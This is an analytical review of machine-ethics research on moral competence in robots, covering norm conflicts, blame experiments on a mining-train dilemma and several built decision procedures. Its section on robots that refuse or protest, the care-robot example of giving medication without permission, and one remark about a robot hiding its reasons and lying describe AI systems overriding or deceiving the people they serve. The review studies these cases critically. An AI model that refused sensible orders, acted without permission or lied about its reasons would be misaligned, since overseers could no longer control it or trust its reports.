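A robot that learns norms from common behaviour may learn bad ones. If the staff of a care home rarely ask residents before washing them, and nobody complains, a robot that learned from how often people do something and whether they are punished for it would conclude that consent doesn't matter there. Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, repeats a related warning from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn that systems which acquire their morality from experience can absorb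 prejudices about skin colour. The hierarchy gives some protection because a robot could compare a local habit with a value such as respect, but only if it did not learn what respect means from the same staff.

Someone also has to decide whose norms a robot should learn. Schmiljun (2017), in *Robot Morality*, asks whether designers should use all the world's norms or go country by country. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, 16 members of the public (19% of participants) were concerned about how robots would handle morality, and one asked who could say that the programmer's opinions were right. Malle and Scheutz can answer that a robot needs only the norms of its own workplace, which makes the task smaller but does not help when people in that workplace disagree.

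Even norms that everyone accepts can conflict. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, describe human norms as a partly inconsistent network of obligations with different priorities and strengths. They write out the care robot's problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. With O for "it is obligatory that", the argument runs:

1. If the robot has no permission, O(it does not give the medication).
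2. If the patient is in pain, O(it gives the medication).
3. The robot has no permission.
4. The patient is in pain.
5. From 1 and 3, O(it does not give the medication).
6. From 2 and 4, O(it gives the medication).
7. The robot cannot both give the medication and not give it.

Both rules are reasonable, and a robot could usually obey both. They conflict only when the patient is in pain and the supervisor can't be reached, so designers who didn't consider that combination would miss the problem.

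Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot could use the principle that "ought" implies "can". It cannot obtain permission because the connection is down, so it has no obligation to obtain it. They also let the robot drop rule 1, give the medication and keep a record of its reasoning for the supervisor. But the principle does not justify dropping rule 1. A person who cannot get a driving licence because the office is closed has no duty to get one that day, but is still not allowed to drive. The robot needs a reason to think that the ban matters less than the patient's pain, and that again depends on how strongly each norm binds. Programs that choose between conflicting norms exist, but someone has to give them the strengths of the norms or a way to learn them.

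### Words, judgements and actions

People use moral words to teach norms and to blame, excuse and forgive each other. Malle and Scheutz sort these words into three groups: those for norms and personal qualities, those for violations and the people who commit them, and those for responses to violations. In 2015 they proposed starting a robot's moral vocabulary with a structured list of keywords. Language models now use this vocabulary fluently without such a list, but that doesn't prove they have the other four elements of moral competence. A care robot that can define "neglect" must also be able to recognise neglect when the robot enters a room. Schmiljun asks why a machine should need human words when binary code is more precise. *Learning How to Behave* replies that the robot needs them mainly to talk to people.

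Moral judgement begins with noticing that something has violated a norm. To judge the person responsible, people also need to know whether she caused the event, whether she meant to, what she was thinking and what she could have done instead. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who took a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people think she did so intentionally. The remaining doubt disappears if they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, but if they learn that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, they no longer see a theft.

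A program could get this example right by reacting to the words "needed" and "forgot". The task would be much harder for a robot in the shop, because it would only see a woman walk out wearing a shirt. Malle and Scheutz accept that visual events are harder to interpret than sentences, and suggest restricting a robot to the kinds of places where it will work.

Malle and Scheutz see no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires emotion, since people can make moral judgements without feeling much. Schmiljun objects that they give emotion too little attention, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's experiments on how intuitive and emotional most human judgement is. Both views can be right, because the way people usually judge need not be the only way to judge well. Malle and Scheutz do think emotion matters when a robot speaks. A robot that flatly announced that a man deserved "a significant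 amount of blame" for hitting a child in the face could upset the people around it, who expect criticism to come with some concern or outrage.

Being able to judge others doesn't guarantee acting well. Young children, for example, notice many violations but often struggle to fit norms into their own plans. To make moral decisions, a robot would have to represent its options, look for relevant information, weigh values and probabilities, and settle on an action that it could still revise. Malle and Scheutz think this differs from other decision making only because norms guide and limit the choice. They don't require free will in any deep sense, because most people seem to use the term to mean only the ability to choose and act without much obstruction. They also don't require the robot to feel another person's pain, as long as it reliably acts to reduce it. The hard part is the weighing. Scheutz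 had earlier raised the problem of comparing a wounded person's life with units of energy, and calling the process norm-guided does not solve it.

Communication matters most in Malle and Scheutz's account, because the main social function of morality is to let people regulate each other's behaviour. A robot would have to give reasons for its intentional actions and causes for its accidents. It should be able to say why it chose to withhold medicine, for example, or what made it drop a glass and how it could have prevented that. Malle and Scheutz say that working out what would have happened otherwise is extremely difficult unless the robot works in a narrow domain. People are also likely to see a robot as low in status and may resent its criticism, so it would need the tact to keep quiet sometimes, unless someone's safety is at stake. Schmiljun worries that a robot following some higher norm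 might hide its real reasons and lie.

### Is a list of elements a competence?

Malle and Scheutz (2015) explicitly allow partial moral competence, and they distinguish competence from the properties that might make something a person. In *Robot Morality*, Schmiljun misreads them on both points. He compares the framework to a theory of vending machines, in which adding the right inputs puts the machine in the right state. On his reading, a robot is morally competent only if it has all five elements, and a robot with all five would have so many features of a person that we would have to accept it as one.

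Schmiljun makes a better objection in the later *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, where he argues that the word "elements" suggests separate objects that designers can add, change or leave out. He prefers the theory of the psychologist Georg Lind, who defines moral competence as the ability to resolve conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thinking and discussion, without violence or deceit. Lind distinguishes two inseparable aspects of the moral self. *Moral orientation* is the kind of principle a person prefers. Following the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, Lind recognises six kinds, ranging from avoiding injury to oneself, through respect for the laws of one's society, to universal principles of justice. *Moral competence* is the ability to apply such an orientation consistently, and with attention to differences, as situations change.

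Suppose a care robot has a norm of respecting patients' wishes and correctly classifies sentences about consent, but fails to apply the norm whenever a patient speaks unclearly. It has at least part of several elements on Malle and Scheutz's list, but Lind would still call its competence low. Following his theory, designers could test whether a robot applies the same principle across many different cases. The list of five elements gives them no such test, because it doesn't describe how well the elements must work together.

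This objection applies less to Malle and Scheutz than Schmiljun suggests. They treat some elements as prerequisites for others, and they say that judgement, decision and communication count as moral only because they depend on norms. Schmiljun's alternative also keeps most of their list. He matches the system of norms to Lind's orientation, and judgement and decision to Lind's competence. He calls vocabulary and communication cognitive tools. He thinks the two accounts can be merged, but leaves open how to turn moral orientations into algorithms and whether a robot needs all six. Lind wrote only about human beings. Schmiljun also sets a practical limit that Scheutz did not, as he considers moral competence unnecessary in a vacuum cleaner.

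### Blame on the mining train

If moral competence consists of what people expect, experiments can show whether they expect the same of robots as of humans. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. The participants read about four miners on a runaway train in a mine. The train will hit a wall and kill them unless someone switches it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner who is working there. Some participants read that a human repairman could switch the train, and others that an advanced repair robot could.

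Participants generally thought the human was permitted to switch the train, but they blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing. They more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than the human when it did not. According to the review in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people blamed robots almost as much for refraining as for acting. So this choice affected the human's blame much more than the robot's.

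The text did not describe what the robot looked like. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, therefore added drawings of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary computer system called an "AI", and a human. They ran three online experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 participants. Each participant saw one agent make one decision and rated its blame on a slider from none to the most possible. In the third experiment the agent could stop the train by dropping a heavy cart onto the track. The average ratings from the first and third experiments were:

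| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, neutral wording | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with a picture | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the humanoid robot and the AI more for acting than for not acting, as they did with humans. Malle and Scheutz conclude that people find it more acceptable for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four, but only if the robot looks like a machine.

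The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In the second and largest experiment, participants blamed every agent more for acting, including the mechanical robot, which Malle and Scheutz report as a failure to replicate. In the first experiment, the direct comparison between the two robots gave a p-value of .11, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nine even if the drawing had no effect. In the third, the comparison between the human and the mechanical robot gave .08. The reported p-value for the text-only comparison is .031, but that matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about .06. Together, the three experiments make a small difference between humans and mechanical robots plausible, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a human-like body removes it.

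Other researchers have found different effects of appearance. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues at the University of Helsinki found that people judged the moral decisions of human-like robots more harshly than the same decisions by humans or by robots that looked like machines. In the mining train case, people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents* also reviews work by Komatsu and colleagues, who found that neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the action was.

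People may also object to a machine deciding at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies that found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war. They traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. This finding is compatible with the mining experiments, because someone can think that a robot should never have been in charge of the switch but that, once it was, it should have saved the four.

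*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a possible explanation from more than 80 experiments, which is that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This fits how people judged the mechanical robot on the train, but it makes their judgments of the humanoid one harder to explain, unless a human-like drawing leads people to think about intentions.

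More recent work suggests that blame also depends on a machine's independence and role. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compares scenarios in which a human and an AI system swap the roles of giving instructions and carrying them out. When the AI had little agency, participants blamed the human heavily in either role, with averages of about 87. When it had moderate agency, blame depended much more on the roles, with averages of 50 for the human and 74 for the AI in one arrangement, and 94 for the human and 26 for the AI in the other. Studies of car accidents conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver had both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. People do not consistently blame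 machines more or less than humans.

### Robots that refuse or protest

Nobody has given the robot on the train an order, but a robot that works for people will more often have to decide whether to obey one. Scheutz's earlier experiments had suggested that people accept a robot's disobedience for the sake of the team's goal if the robot justifies it. In *Investigating the Effects of Robotic Displays of Protest and Distress* (2012), Gordon Briggs and Scheutz had participants order a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. For some participants, the robot objected and appeared more and more upset if they insisted. These participants were less likely to make the robot finish the job.

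A robot that can change a person's mind could be useful when that person gives a harmful order. But in the experiment, knocking down a tower of cans would have hurt no one, and the robot's distress was a programmed display. The experiment therefore shows that protest can work, but not that people respond to the moral quality of the reason. A robot could use the same display to defend a mistaken refusal or to make someone feel guilty for giving a sensible order.

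*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* summarises studies of nurses, which are closer to the care robot's situation. People accept it when either a human or a robot nurse disobeys an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. They also accept a human nurse's decision to force medication on a patient, but not a robot's, even when the circumstances and results are identical. People therefore seem more willing to let a robot refrain from overriding a patient than to let it override one, which suggests that they do not simply want robots to obey.

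### What can blame ratings show?

Scheutz and Malle argue that it is important to find out what ordinary people expect of machines in moral dilemmas, and for some purposes it clearly is. If something a care robot does is likely to outrage relatives, its makers should know beforehand, and the robot should be ready to explain what it did. But experiments on people's expectations cannot settle what the robot ought to do.

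The mining experiments provide the best reason for caution about using blame ratings to decide what a robot should do. In the first picture experiment, half the participants read that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", while the others read about switching it onto the side rail. The difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared with the wording about the miner, although the tracks, the number of people and the deaths were the same. If blame ratings determined the right action for a robot, the right action would depend on how someone described the situation. It might also depend on the robot's appearance, in which case a manufacturer could change the robot's duties by changing its design, for example by adding a face.

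Blame is only one part of how people judge an agent. Participants blamed the human more if he intervened than if he stood back, but they also rated him as more intelligent and trustworthy. An engineer who designs a robot to minimize blame might therefore build one that people trust less.

Between 23% and 36% of participants in the three picture experiments explicitly denied that an artificial agent was a proper target of blame, and some of them set the slider to zero. Their zero means something different from a zero given by someone who thinks the robot chose well. Malle and Scheutz sensibly repeated the analysis without the participants who rejected the question, but the result then describes only people who accept that a robot can deserve blame.

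Answers may change again when people meet a robot in person. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found that laboratory participants were unwilling to blame or punish a robot, while online participants were more inclined to punish it. The train experiments were all online, and their participants never had to deal with the robot they judged.

Some philosophers think people should not blame robots, even if they are inclined to. *Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming a robot fails to meet the rational conditions for blame and is morally wrong. Malle and Scheutz see blame as a way of teaching that gives a wrongdoer reasons not to repeat the offence, so it can regulate a robot only if the robot can learn from it. Nothing in the story of the mining train suggests that the repair robot can learn from blame.

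The finding about forced medication is a useful warning to makers of care robots that families may object to a robot doing what they would accept from a nurse. Whether forcing the medication would be wrong depends on how ill the patient is, whether she can decide for herself and what will happen to her without it, none of which blame ratings measure.

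## How have moral decision procedures been built into robots, and how well did they work?

Few of the moral decision procedures designed by machine ethicists have controlled a physical robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier projects that had equipped real robots with moral principles, even limited ones. One was Winfield's own at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and the other was Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's. Most other designs have run only in simulation, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

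### Simulating the consequences

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a "consequence engine", a simulator that tries out a robot's possible next actions before the robot takes any of them. Every half second the program goes through these steps:

1. It takes in the position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. It simulates each possible action for the next ten seconds and predicts what will happen to everyone.
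3. It scores each outcome for danger, once for the robot and once for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It applies a rule to the scores and passes the result to the robot's ordinary controller.

In the example that Winfield and colleagues use to explain the rule, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
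| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule picks the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous to her. Here that is "ahead right", which makes the robot bump into the person at low speed before she reaches the hole.

The designers supplied all the moral content, both the danger scores and the priority of people over robots. The priority is absolute, which has odd results. If one action scores 0 for the robot and 1 for the person, and another scores 10 for the robot and 0 for the person, the robot chooses the second and destroys itself to spare the person a slight risk. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson rejects fixed rankings of this kind. He thinks a robot also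 has a duty to maintain itself, and that the situation determines which duty matters more.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square. One robot, A, used the engine, which ran on a laptop and could test about 30 actions every half second. Other e-pucks stood in for people. They could detect obstacles but not the hole, so A could save one by driving into its path to make it turn away.

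A on its own always avoided the hole. When one stand-in headed for the hole, A saved it in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs there were. They then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, from equal distances, and repeated this 33 times:

| Stand-ins saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the failed run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, the engine did not favour either stand-in, so A tried to reach both and reached neither. They attribute the successes to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first. Gizmodo's *Cool Experiment Puts Asimov's First Law of Robotics to the Test* overdramatises the 14 failures by quoting a *New Scientist* report that A wasted time "fretting over its decision".

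The researchers could have added a rule for choosing between the two stand-ins, but left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That would be a good reason if one stand-in represented a child and the other an adult, but these two were identical, so A only had to pick one and stick with its choice. The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of its earlier choices. Michael Anderson suggests that when duties are almost tied and time is up, a machine can choose either. A rule like that would probably have prevented many of the failures without any further moral knowledge.

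Simulation lets the robot handle positions and headings that nobody planned for, but not dangers that are missing from the simulator. The programmers had put the hole into A's model of the world, and A could not respond to changes in its surroundings. If they had left out a second hole, the engine would have scored driving a person into it as 0. The engine also assumed that everyone would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, although frequent updates corrected much of the error.

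In the blog post *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014), Winfield says he does not claim that the robot is ethical in any sense an ethicist might accept. Whether the experiment shows ethical decision-making at all is disputed. He and Dieter Vanderelst later used the same approach in a robot that waved its arms when a person was about to press the wrong button. Vanderelst also programmed new experiments with two robots in danger. In *Could we make a moral machine*, Winfield presents a video in which the "indecisive" rescuer saves both. Winfield regards all this as research into what a moral machine would need, and writes in Poulsen and colleagues that he is sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

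### Learning a principle from ethicists' judgements

The Andersons get their ranking of actions from ethicists. They start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. The theory has no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so the Andersons collect cases on which ethicists agree and have a program find a principle that fits them all.

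The Andersons' first program dealt with patients who refuse treatment. A health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Each option satisfies or violates each duty to a degree between +2 and −2, which gives 18 possible cases in which one option is better than the other. The Andersons supplied the right answers to four of them. The program inferred from these that the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm or severely violate the duty to do good. This principle also gave the right answers in the other 14 cases. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) presents the result as evidence that a machine can derive a principle from examples and act on it, at least in a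 limited domain.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extend the method to any domain in which ethicists can supply cases. The principle consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every duty:

p(a₁, a₂) is true if there is a clause j such that Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty i.

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is ethically preferable to a₂. Δdᵢ is the degree to which a₁ satisfies duty i minus the degree to which a₂ does, and vᵢⱼ is the minimum that clause j sets for that difference. When vᵢⱼ is negative, a₁ may do somewhat worse than a₂ on that duty and still be preferable.

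Anderson and Anderson illustrate the learning process with a car that can take control from its driver. The example starts with three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

1. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist says the car should not take control. Subtracting the scores for taking control from the scores for not doing so gives (0, 0, 2).
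2. The program creates the opposite case, (0, 0, −2), as an example of a wrong answer.
3. It starts with a clause so permissive, (−2, −2, −2), that it accepts both.
4. It raises the minimums until the clause rejects the wrong answer. Raising the third to −1 is enough.
5. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane although nothing is in the way. The ethicist says the car should take control, which gives (0, 2, −2).
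6. No single clause now accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones, so the program adds another. The principle becomes (−2, −1, −1) or (−2, 1, −2).

This technique, inductive logic programming, is a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. It needs very few examples, and people can trace each clause back to the cases it came from. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then correct a verdict, name a morally relevant difference that the scores have missed, or use a finer scale.

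The Andersons then used a learned principle to control a robot that helps an elderly person. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it works. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low. A decision tree, which the program learned from an ethicist's examples, converts these facts into scores for each possible action. The robot then uses the principle to sort the actions and takes the best one.

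Suppose the patient's medicine is due, the robot has reminded her, she has refused, and the robot's battery is full. The scores are below. Two further duties concern patients who are inactive or do not interact with the robot, but every action scores 0 on those.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for use | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
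| Remind patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

"Warn patient" means telling her that the robot will notify an overseer if she keeps refusing. To compare this with notifying the overseer immediately, the robot subtracts the second row from the first. The result is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), because a warning violates her autonomy less and the two actions are otherwise equal. The warning passes because these differences meet the minimums in one of the ten clauses, which are (0, −1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for the two further duties. The reverse comparison gives (0, 0, 0, 0, −1), which satisfies none of the clauses. The robot therefore prefers the warning, which also beats the other four actions.

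The verdict seems sensible, but it depends on a difference of one point. If the ethicist's examples had led the decision tree to score the warning −2 for autonomy, the two actions would have tied. Some scores are also hard to understand. It isn't obvious why waiting for a task is scored as good for the patient when she has just refused her medicine. The principle cannot detect mistaken scores because they are its inputs.

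Anderson and Anderson tested the principles by putting 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions came from four domains: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with every answer. Without that ethicist, the rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Most of the remaining agreement is also on training cases, so it mainly shows that the other ethicists agree with the project's ethicist.

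New cases can reveal gaps in a principle. After six driving cases, the program had learned that one action is preferable to another if it better keeps the car in its lane, whatever else happens, or if it better prevents imminent harm to people. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, forcing the car back is preferable by the first clause, and leaving the driver alone is preferable by the second. Liao and colleagues treat such a conflict as a tie, so the principle would not favor sparing the pedestrian. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are too few to cover everything a car might meet. An ethicist could repair this gap by adding the case, but only if someone thinks of it first.

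Liao and colleagues address two other weaknesses. The original robot could not explain its choices, so they represent each action as an argument that other arguments can defeat. This lets the robot report that it rejected notifying the overseer because a warning respects the patient's autonomy more. They also let the robot resolve conflicting sensor readings. If the readings indicate that the battery is both low and full, and also abnormal, the robot rejects the reading that it is full. These changes make the robot's reasoning easier to check, but the scores and the principle still come from the ethicists.

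### Breaking as few norms as possible

Scheutz and Malle had pointed out that a robot can only choose between conflicting norms if it knows how strong each one is. Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, designed a planner that uses such strengths. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and they give each norm a weight. The planner also has a model of the robot's world, with the probability of each result of each action. It looks for the policy, a plan that says what to do in every situation, with the lowest expected cost:

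minimise E[w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ]

Here wᵢ is the weight of norm i and Vᵢ is the amount by which the robot violates it, roughly the number of moments one would have to ignore for the robot to have obeyed the norm. The planner penalizes violations, so it can still rank plans when norms conflict. In many older logics of obligation, a conflict between two norms makes everything obligatory, which gives a robot no way to choose.

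The care robot from Scheutz's earlier example shows what this adds, with numbers invented for illustration. Giving medicine without permission costs 5, and every minute in which the patient is in pain costs 1. The supervisor is equally likely to reply after 2 minutes or after 12, and the pain stops as soon as the robot gives the medicine. The robot could follow any of three policies:

- Giving the medicine at once costs 5.
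- Waiting for the supervisor, however long it takes, costs an average of (2 + 12)/2 = 7.
- Waiting 2 minutes and then giving the medicine if there is no reply costs 2, plus an even chance of a further 5, which comes to 4.5.

The third policy is the best, and it is what many people would do. The planner finds this compromise without a rule telling the robot to wait two minutes, because it accounts for what the robot may learn while waiting.

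However, the answer depends on how the designers divide up time. If the planner counts half-minutes and keeps the same weights, the three costs become 5, 14 and 6.5, and the robot gives the medicine at once, even though nothing about the patient or the supervisor has changed. Designers can correct this by adjusting the weights, but only if they notice the problem. The planner also comes close to the "moral utility function" that Scheutz had criticised two years earlier, because it too reduces everything to a single number, though people can at least see which norm each part of the cost comes from.

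Anderson and Anderson object to weights in general, and say they have proved that adding up weighted duties cannot capture how duties interact. The objection is less serious for this planner because its norms can contain conditions. For example, designers can write a norm that forbids overriding a patient's refusal only when the patient's decision is autonomous.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner in a simulation of a vacuum-cleaning robot, as a proof of concept. People supply the norms and weights, although Kasenberg and Scheutz also worked on inferring norms in temporal logic from observed behaviour. The planner cannot count an event as a violation if its model of the world leaves that event out. It can handle unexpected combinations of things the model does include, the kind of case the care robot's designers got wrong.

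### Correcting a robot's reasons

Research on moral robots has since made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz at Saarland University, adds moral reasoning to this method. In the thesis, a simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge over a river. Some of the people walking about fall into the water and drown unless the robot rescues them. If the robot collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them in.

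The simplest approach is to include morality in the reward. Dargasz gives an example in which the robot earns 1 for delivering the package and 1 for rescuing everyone in the water, and loses 1 for pushing someone in. Like most such programs, the robot also discounts later rewards, for instance by 1% per move. Suppose it can save a drowning person only by pushing someone else in, and completes the rescue ten moves after the push. Ignoring the reward for delivery, the push and rescue are worth −1 + 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.10, while doing nothing is worth 0. The robot lets the person drown because of a discount meant to help it learn, although nobody decided that pushing someone in was worse than leaving someone to die.

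Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose method Dargasz describes, multiply the moral part of the reward by a number just large enough that the robot never sacrifices it for a faster delivery. How the robot resolves the conflict between the two people still depends on the numbers within the moral part.

Dargasz's robot keeps moral reasons separate from rewards. It works as follows:

1. The robot establishes whether someone is on the bridge (B) and whether someone is in the water (D).
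2. A reasoning unit applies default rules, which hold unless a rule with higher priority overrides them. B gives the robot a reason not to push anyone in, and D gives it a reason to attempt a rescue.
3. If the robot can satisfy both obligations, it must do so. If it cannot, the rule with higher priority prevails.
4. Separate parts of the program carry out the obligations. The design allows a "shield" to block moves that might push someone in, while a neural network learns how to reach a drowning person.
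5. If there is no obligation, the robot gets on with its delivery.

The robot learns these rules case by case through corrections from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people affected by the robot. If the robot passes a drowning person without helping, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the reasoning unit adds the rule. The judge can correct the robot's priorities in the same way.

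In Dargasz's first tests, the robot learned rules from this feedback and acted on the obligations it derived. But the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show only that the robot can learn a given set of moral priorities. The tests did not examine whether people could agree on the corrections or would give them consistently.

Dargasz argues that the design avoids committing the robot to a moral theory. She thinks rewards suit consequentialism, while systems that use rules to filter out forbidden actions, such as the "normative supervisor" of Neufeld and colleagues, suit duty-based theories. People often act on reasons without knowing which theory is correct, and she thinks a robot could too. But her robot's rules and priorities look much like those of a normative supervisor, and on the bridge the two could behave identically. The clearer difference is that her robot learns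 its rules from corrections.

The priorities are also crude. If the robot has learned to put rescue first, it does so whether the chance of pushing the other person in is 1% or 99%. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about the case depend on such probabilities, and she includes the neglect of consequences and their likelihood among the framework's problems.

The robot handles unforeseen cases worse than the other designs in one respect, because it continues its delivery until somebody corrects it. In a simulation this harms no one, but on a real bridge someone would drown before the robot received its first correction. Designers would therefore have to teach the robot in simulation, where they can include only the emergencies they have thought of. However, a single correction applies to every later case with the same morally relevant facts, regardless of where the people are standing.

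### Combining values and different people's views

All four designs have to combine conflicting considerations. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) makes this step explicit. Designers sort values into layers, and the program uses a lower layer only if the options tie in every layer above it. Within a layer, it can score each option 1 for every value it promotes, −1 for every value it goes against and 0 for every value it doesn't affect, then add up the scores.

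Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. He could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it promotes Hal's life but goes against Carla's life and her property rights. If the top layer contains only Hal's life, he should take the insulin. If it contains both lives, each option scores 0 there, because one life counts for it and the other against. The choice then depends on the layer below, which contains property, so Hal should leave the insulin alone.

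Strangely, property decides whether someone lives. This happens because Hal's death without insulin and the danger to Carla are scored as equally bad, regardless of how likely each is. If Carla has plenty of insulin, taking some does not endanger her, so the score for her life becomes 0 and the egalitarian version of Hal should take it. Badea allows finer scores and weights, which would help, but someone must supply those too.

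A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the probability that the theory is correct, then add the results. Suppose a designer gives 90% to a theory that scores an action −1 and 10% to one that scores it +20. The total is −0.9 + 2 = 1.1, so the robot performs an action that is probably wrong. This may be reasonable if the 20 reflects the real stakes, but moral theories have no common scale, and the 20 may reflect only how somebody chose to write the second theory down. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman therefore tried voting methods, in which a theory's influence depends on its probability and large scores alone cannot give it control. They tested these methods on simple grid versions of the trolley problem.

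People can also disagree with each other even when none of them is unsure. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao et al., 2023) proposes a component that represents the norms of everyone with a stake in a machine, such as its manufacturer, its user and the legal authorities. The component first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments settle the matter, since one party's argument may defeat another's. If that fails, it combines all their norms and tries again. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view should prevail in that context. This is better than pretending that everyone agrees, but the last step leaves the moral question to whoever writes those rules.

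### How much calculation does morality require?

Every extra value, theory or person gives the robot more to calculate, and it may have only seconds. Jakob Stenseke (2024) finds in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, duty-based theories and virtue ethics are intractable, which means that as the problems get larger, they soon need more computation than any machine could do in a reasonable time. Changing to another moral theory therefore does not remove the difficulty, and a machine usually has to give up some accuracy to gain speed.

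The engine in Winfield's robot could simulate about 30 actions, each for ten seconds, in half a second. Considering every sequence of two actions within the same ten seconds would require 30 × 30 = 900 simulations and take 15 seconds, by which time the stand-in would already be in the hole. Sequences of three actions would take seven and a half minutes. A faster computer would help, but each further action in the sequence would still multiply the number of simulations by 30.

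Following rules can also require a lot of computation. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner tracks whether the robot is obeying each norm by adding a small set of states to its model of the world. With ten norms of three states each, the model can become 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as large. A robot that applies two rules about a bridge has very little to calculate, but one that must check every possible plan against many interacting rules may need as much computation as one that predicts consequences.

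Stenseke's results describe how the amount of computation grows as problems get larger, so they do not show that a particular small problem is too hard. The Andersons' care robot distinguishes ten yes-or-no facts, which allow at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) situations. Its makers could work out the best action for each one in advance and store the answers. The robot would then respond almost instantly, and ethicists could inspect the entire list before anyone used the robot. Twenty facts would allow more than a million situations, too many for ethicists to check one by one, although a computer could still store them.

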